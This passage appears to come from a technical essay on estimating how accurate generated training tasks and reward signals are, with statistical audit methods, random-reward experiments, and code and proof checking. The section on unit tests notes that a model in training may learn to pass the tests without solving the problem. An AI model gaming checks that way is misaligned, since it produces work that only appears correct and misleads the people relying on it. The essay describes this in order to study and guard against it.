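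Training can push the learner towards a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with majority-vote answers in which only 37% of the stored answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose eight attempts at a question are all wrong. Two give 12, and the other six each give a different number. The system stores 12 because it is the most common answer. The six other attempts rightly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But the two attempts that gave 12 have an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25, so training pushes the learner towards 12.

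Two data sets with the same answer accuracy can therefore do different amounts of damage. Wrong answers from an unrelated model may mostly waste computing time, while wrong answers that the learner already tends to give will strengthen its mistakes. Comparing the stored answers with a reference model's doesn't distinguish the two kinds, but an audit could do so by also comparing the mismatches with the learner's own attempts.

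### When random rewards appear to work

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on its answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is weak evidence that stored answers don't need checking, because Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

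One explanation involves clipping, which limits how far a single training step can change the probability of a word. A random reward favours no answer on average, but clipping can make the updates lopsided and strengthen the model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's habit is a code-like style of reasoning that works well on these problems. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. The paper also notes that Qwen-Math's starting score depends heavily on the prompt's format, so some reported gains may partly reflect a poor starting prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite an argument that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and that they come from the strength of the original model.

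Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with meaningless rewards activates shortcuts to memorised answers, and tries to locate the network layers involved.

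*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that, more generally, a model's earlier training matters. It applied reinforcement learning to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of initial training. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and some from the middle of training also reached high accuracy with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so these versions must have been drawing on abilities they already had.

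The explanations aren't mutually exclusive, and the experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping rules. But the experiments undermine a common argument for generated tasks, that the stored answers must be good because the model improved after training on them. A control run with random rewards, scored on a benchmark newer than the model, would make that argument much stronger.

### Imperfect filters and model collapse

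A model that trains on generated data can lose performance, a problem known as model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tested whether selecting the data could prevent this on two tasks, calculating matrix eigenvalues and summarising news. Training on unselected output lowered performance, but selecting the better outputs prevented the decline, even when the verifier that chose them was imperfect.

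The reason is that a filter can improve a data set without being right every time. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, and the filter keeps a share $k_c$ of the correct answers and $k_w$ of the wrong ones, answer accuracy after filtering is

$$\frac{a k_c}{a k_c + (1-a)k_w}.$$

If 60% of the generated answers are correct ($a = 60\%$), a filter that keeps 70% of the correct answers ($k_c$) and 20% of the wrong ones ($k_w$) raises accuracy to 84% but discards half the data. Filtering raises accuracy whenever $k_c$ is larger than $k_w$. When the two models make the same errors, they agree on wrong answers, which raises $k_w$. If the filter kept 70% of the wrong answers too, the team would discard 30% of the data and accuracy would stay at 60%.

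Feng and colleagues supported their experiments with a theoretical analysis of a much simpler problem, in which a model learns to separate two overlapping groups of points. With enough data, correct labels in such problems can outweigh wrong ones that are scattered at random. This is less reassuring for generated tasks, because a model may make the same mistake on every question of one type, and training on more of those questions would reinforce it.

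### Known accuracy, round by round

Most self-training experiments can't directly compare answer accuracy with performance because the true answers are unknown. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used tasks with known answers in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. Their method splits a hard task into easier parts, has the model answer each part, and combines the results into a stored answer for the whole task. The model trains on these combined answers and moves on to harder tasks in the next round. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not to choose which tasks to keep.

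Wrong answers made the model much less accurate when it learned to add long numbers. The method split each number into blocks and added the blocks separately, which gives the wrong sum if a digit has to carry from one block to the next. Without a filter, 61% of the stored answers were wrong in the first round and 84% in the last, and the final model solved 33.5% of sums with 8 to 23 digits. A filter that removed sums with such carries kept errors below 3%, and the final model solved 93.7%. It could also solve sums of the kind the filter had removed.

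In a programming task, the model improved even though its training answers became less accurate. It learned to chain together text-processing commands, with chains of two commands in the first round and four in the third. Over these rounds, the share of stored answers that were correct fell from 91% to 70%. Yet the model's accuracy on chains of six commands rose by 21 points between the end of the first round and the end of the third. Despite their errors, the later, harder tasks taught the model to handle longer chains.

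Equal accuracy didn't guarantee equal value, either. On questions that require several facts, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on combined answers that were 42% to 50% correct, and its test scores rose by 8 to 11 points. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on its own direct answers to the full questions, which were 45% to 53% correct, and made little or no progress. The combined answers helped because they were better than what the smaller model could manage directly, which was right on only 29% of the first-round questions. The larger model was practising answers it already gave. (The combined answers had an outside advantage, though, because people had written the breakdown of each question into steps.)

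Flawed stored answers can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. On a task that applies five operations to a string of letters, a model trained directly with reinforcement learning never produced a correct attempt, so it had no rewards to learn from. After a short round of fine-tuning on combined answers, 77% of which were correct, the model produced enough correct attempts to start learning and reached 19.2% accuracy with half as much generated text.

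Finally, training tasks with very accurate answers could still lack an important kind of example. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The method joined two shorter strings and stored the longer of their two runs as the answer, and a filter removed cases where a run continued across the join. About 99% of the remaining answers were correct, and the final model was right 97.6% of the time on longer strings. But its accuracy fell almost to zero when a run across the join was at least three symbols longer than the longest run in either half. The filter had removed every example of this kind, so an audit of the remaining tasks would have found almost nothing wrong.

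## Better estimates from small human samples and independent checks

A few hundred human grades can turn an agreement rate into a defensible estimate of answer accuracy, without assuming how often models share mistakes. For some tasks, a computer can check the answer without people or a reference model.

### Grading matches and mismatches

Suppose a reference model answers 1,000 generated tasks and matches the stored answer on 630 of them. The auditor draws 100 of these matches and 100 of the 370 mismatches at random, and people grade the stored answers. They mark 85 of the stored answers right in the first group and 20 in the second. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives

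$$0.63\times0.85+0.37\times0.20\approx0.61,$$

with a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{0.63^2\,\frac{0.85\times0.15}{100}+0.37^2\,\frac{0.20\times0.80}{100}}\approx0.053.$$

The estimate is therefore 61%, plus or minus 5.3 points. Grading 200 tasks drawn at random from all 1,000 would have given a margin of 6.8 points, and reaching 5.3 would have taken about 330 tasks. Grading by group is more precise because it fixes the number of mismatches in the sample, which would otherwise vary by chance. The exact split matters little, since a near-ideal split of 120 matches and 80 mismatches would lower the margin only to 5.2. If the 1,000 tasks are themselves a sample from a much larger data set, the 63% is also uncertain, which raises the margin to 5.6.

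Grading only the mismatches misses shared errors, which occur only among the matches. In this example, the reference model gave the same wrong answer as the stored one in 15% of the matches, or about 95 tasks. An auditor who graded only the mismatches and assumed every match was right would report 70%.

The 63% agreement rate is close to the 61% estimate only because about 74 mismatches in which the stored answer was right nearly offset the 95 shared errors.

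Even if all 100 graded matches had been right, almost 4% of all matches could still be wrong. The graders shouldn't know which group a task comes from, because knowing that the answers matched might make them more lenient. They should also count any answer to an invalid question as wrong. Any grading mistakes carry over into the estimate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Another way to use the grades is to measure how often a match or mismatch is misleading and correct the agreement rate accordingly. The method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

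Let the sensitivity $q_1$ be the share of right stored answers that match the reference model's, and let the specificity $q_0$ be the share of wrong stored answers that don't. If $a$ is answer accuracy, the agreement rate is

$$A=a\,q_1+(1-a)(1-q_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{A+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}.$$

The earlier formula for independent errors has the same form, but it uses assumed error rates instead of measured ones. In the example, $q_1$ is 0.88 and $q_0$ is 0.76, and the correction again gives 61%.

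The corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few grades. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. A separate study had put the test's sensitivity at 94% and its specificity at 97%, and the correction lowered the estimate of HIV prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. Without that false positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%. The standard error of the 2.4% estimate was 3.7 percentage points, so the data were consistent with either figure.

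The division also magnifies sampling errors. If people grade 200 randomly chosen tasks and the auditor uses the grades only to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, the margin of error is about 8 points even when the agreement rate is exact. That is wider than the margin from ignoring the reference model and reporting the share of graded answers that are right. When $q_1+q_0$ is close to 1, a match gives almost no information about correctness and the correction breaks down. The formula can also return an impossible value. With the error rates above, an agreement rate of 20% would give a negative accuracy, which would show that those rates don't fit the data.

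*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* finds that the original confidence interval performs poorly. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a later version that adjusts the counts slightly and works better with small samples.

### Reusing old grades

The Rogan–Gladen correction is attractive mainly because it may let an auditor grade once and reuse the error rates. Suppose agreement falls to 50% in the next round of training. Reusing $q_1$ and $q_0$ gives an answer accuracy of 41%. Reusing the shares of right answers in each group, 85% and 20%, gives 53%. Both calculations use the same grades, but the first assumes that $q_1$ and $q_0$ stayed the same, while the second assumes that the shares did.

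Lee and colleagues argue for keeping $q_1$ and $q_0$. If the stored answers get worse but the judge treats right and wrong answers as before, a larger share of the matches will be wrong, so the 85% will no longer hold. In their simulations of this situation, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. But $q_1$ and $q_0$ will probably change too if the generated questions get harder.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that reusing a judge's error rates across models can reverse their ranking. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones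 for Gemma than for Qwen, so the shared error rates didn't suit both models.

The biology results had warning signs, since $q_1+q_0-1$ was close to zero for Gemma and much higher for Qwen. In mathematics these figures looked acceptable, but the corrected estimates still showed a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets a judge's error rates vary between kinds of output, which could help if the auditor can identify those kinds. When comparing two rounds of training, it is safer to grade a fresh sample from each.

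### Prediction-powered inference

With a fresh random sample, the auditor can measure the gap between agreement and accuracy directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientists who have many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. For an audit, the estimate is

$$\hat a=A-(A_g-a_g),$$

where $A$ is the agreement rate on the ungraded tasks, $A_g$ is the rate on the graded ones, and $a_g$ is the share of graded stored answers that are right. Suppose $A$ is 63%, and that 60% of the graded tasks match and 58% have a right stored answer. Agreement overstates accuracy by 2 points in the sample, so the estimate is 61%.

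The method requires the graded tasks to come from the same distribution as the rest, and the reference model must not have learned from the data in the audit. It doesn't require the reference model to be accurate or its errors to be independent. A poor reference model widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate. The calculation, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator, is much older than language models.

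A refinement called PPI++ writes the estimate as $a_g+\lambda(A-A_g)$ and chooses the weight $\lambda$ that gives the smallest margin. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the reference model. In the example, the best weight is about 0.65, the difference between the two groups' accuracies of 85% and 20%. The table compares the methods for 200 human grades, assuming the reference model has answered so many tasks that the agreement rate is practically exact.

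| Method | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human grades alone | 6.8 |
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen | 8.0 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | 5.7 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 5.2 |
| 100 matches and 100 mismatches | 5.3 |

PPI++ and grading by group are about equally precise because they use the same information. Grading by group is simpler to explain, and it guarantees that people grade enough mismatches when agreement is high. PPI++ is convenient if people have already graded a random sample, but its estimates can still be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

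### A correction from one overall figure

Some papers report only how often a model's labels match human ones overall. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who scored answer checkers against a language model's labels, give a formula for converting such a score into one against human labels:

$$A_H=(2g-1)A_S+1-g.$$

Here $A_S$ is the checker's score against the model's labels, $A_H$ is its estimated score against human labels, and $g$ is the share of labels on which the model and people agree, which is 97.5% in their data. A checker that scores 94% against the model's labels would score 91.8% against human labels.

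The formula assumes that the checker matches the model's label equally often whether that label is right or wrong. A checker with a score of 94% would therefore have to repeat 94% of the model's mistakes. That is conceivable for their own checker, which they trained on the model's labels, and they report that the assumption fits their observations. If a checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the correction should go the other way. With $q_1$ and $q_0$ both at 97.5%, the Rogan–Gladen formula raises 94% to 96.3%. So without knowing how the errors are related, one can't tell whether the true score is above or below 94%.

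When applied to an agreement audit, the formula assumes that matches and mismatches are equally trustworthy, which can be tested by grading both groups. In the example, people confirmed that the stored answer was right in 85% of the matches and wrong in 80% of the mismatches. These shares are similar, and the formula gives 59%, close to the 61% estimated from the human grades. If people had instead confirmed 95% of the matches and only 50% of the mismatches, the stored answers would be 78% accurate, but the formula would give 57%. A gap this large between matches and mismatches is quite plausible because rule-based checkers often reject correct answers.

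The human labels can also be wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 cases in which people and the model disagreed, and attributed 19% to people misreading the material and 17% to the model misreading it. In a third of these cases, the answer was ambiguous, and a grader could reasonably have marked it either way.

### How much human grading a model can save

Statistical corrections can't make human grades unnecessary, and they often save fewer than one might hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for right-or-wrong verdicts and randomly sampled grades, no unbiased method can make each human grade worth more than

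$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

grades used alone, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, $r^2$ is at most one half. The judge can then at best double the value of the human grades, even if it marks millions of answers.

Suppose 90 of 100 stored answers are right, and the judge misjudges 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It rejects 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Although its verdicts are right 90% of the time, a human grade combined with them is only as informative as about 1.6 human grades used alone.

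A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human grades an auditor needs. If 95% of the stored answers are right and a judge passes 95% of answers at random, its verdicts are right 90.5% of the time and its average score is correct. But the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so the auditor needs as many human grades as without the judge.

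In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, adding a judge's verdicts made each grade worth less than two grades without them, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but each grade was still worth less than two when the evaluated model was better than the judge.

The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering, or when the judge is much better than the model it judges. Both are common in audits of generated tasks, where a small model often supplies the stored answers. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the ceiling for prediction-powered inference rises from two to eight. The actual gain can be well below the ceiling. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the match or mismatch is misleading for 17% of tasks,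 and 39% of the stored answers are wrong. The ceiling is therefore 4.6, but each grade is worth only about 1.7.

Lee and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat human grades alone only if both exceed about 85%, and then only over a limited range of accuracies. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of responses to instructions. Better judges can therefore save more human grading, but the saving depends on the task.

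### Running code

A computer can work out the answers to some tasks. If a question shows a short program and an input and asks for the output, running the program gives the answer. *Absolute Zero* uses code execution to check tasks that a model generates. As long as the program returns the same output every time, the stored answer is right, even if two models would make the same mistake.

This guarantee covers only the code. Running the code removes arithmetic mistakes, but the code can still misrepresent the question it was written to answer. For the bakery problem, a program that computes 156 / 12 × 4 runs without error but returns the wrong answer, 52, because it leaves out the three unsold bags. If a second model's program also leaves them out, the two answers will agree.

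The usual check for a programming task is a set of unit tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sorting function tested on three inputs: a list already in order, an empty list and the list 3, 2, 2, 1. A program that only returned the three expected outputs would pass, even though it couldn't sort any other list. More tests make this harder, but they can't cover every input, and a model in training may learn to pass them without solving the problem. Stricter tests also tend to remove hard problems, as the experiments on code data showed.

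### Formal proof

Wilf and colleagues had one model propose specifications, which state mathematically what inputs a program may receive and what conditions its output must satisfy. Another model wrote programs in Rust, along with proofs that they met the specifications, and a tool called Verus checked the proofs. Any program Verus accepts meets its specification for all permitted inputs.

Verus can still reject a correct program, for instance because the proof is incomplete. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained the solver only on accepted programs and did not penalise it for rejected ones. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 25% of a set of verified programming problems that it hadn't trained on at the first attempt. The same model trained without newly proposed problems solved 11%.

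Such a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, Verus would correctly accept a program that always returns an empty list. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In Wilf and colleagues' system, an automatic filter checks that each proposed specification has valid conditions on inputs and outputs, but passing this check doesn't show that the specification describes a sensible task.

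Mathematics has the same difficulty. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. In one problem, Lily gets 3 cookies, eats 5 and gets 3 more. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. If someone writes the problem with natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that Lily ends up with 3 cookies, and if they use integers, it will accept a proof that she ends up with 1. Both proofs are valid, but neither shows that the question makes no sense.

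Translation errors are common enough to matter. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,000 problems that a model had translated into Lean, and used GPT-5 mini to remove those that a translation error had made impossible to prove. This left 3,323 problems, so about a third were removed on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. The filter also checks only for unprovable statements, so it does not catch translation errors that make a problem easier, and proofs of those problems will pass.

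Their system then generated new problems directly in Lean, which avoids translation, but the problems may not be worth solving. When the problem writer earned rewards only for difficulty, more than 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that", often long and convoluted. Lean could check the proofs, but practising on such problems did little to improve the solver. Bailey and colleagues added a guide model, which scored each problem for clarity and relevance to an unsolved target problem. With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter solver eventually solved more of the target problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

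The guide's scores are a model's judgments, and the researchers wrote the guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws. The system relied on people and a model to decide which problems were good, even with perfect proof checking.

For tasks that start as ordinary questions, people can grade a random sample of the translations. They only need to compare each formal statement with its question, which is usually much less work than checking a proof. If 90 of 100 statements match, the auditor can report that about 90% of the translations are faithful, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.
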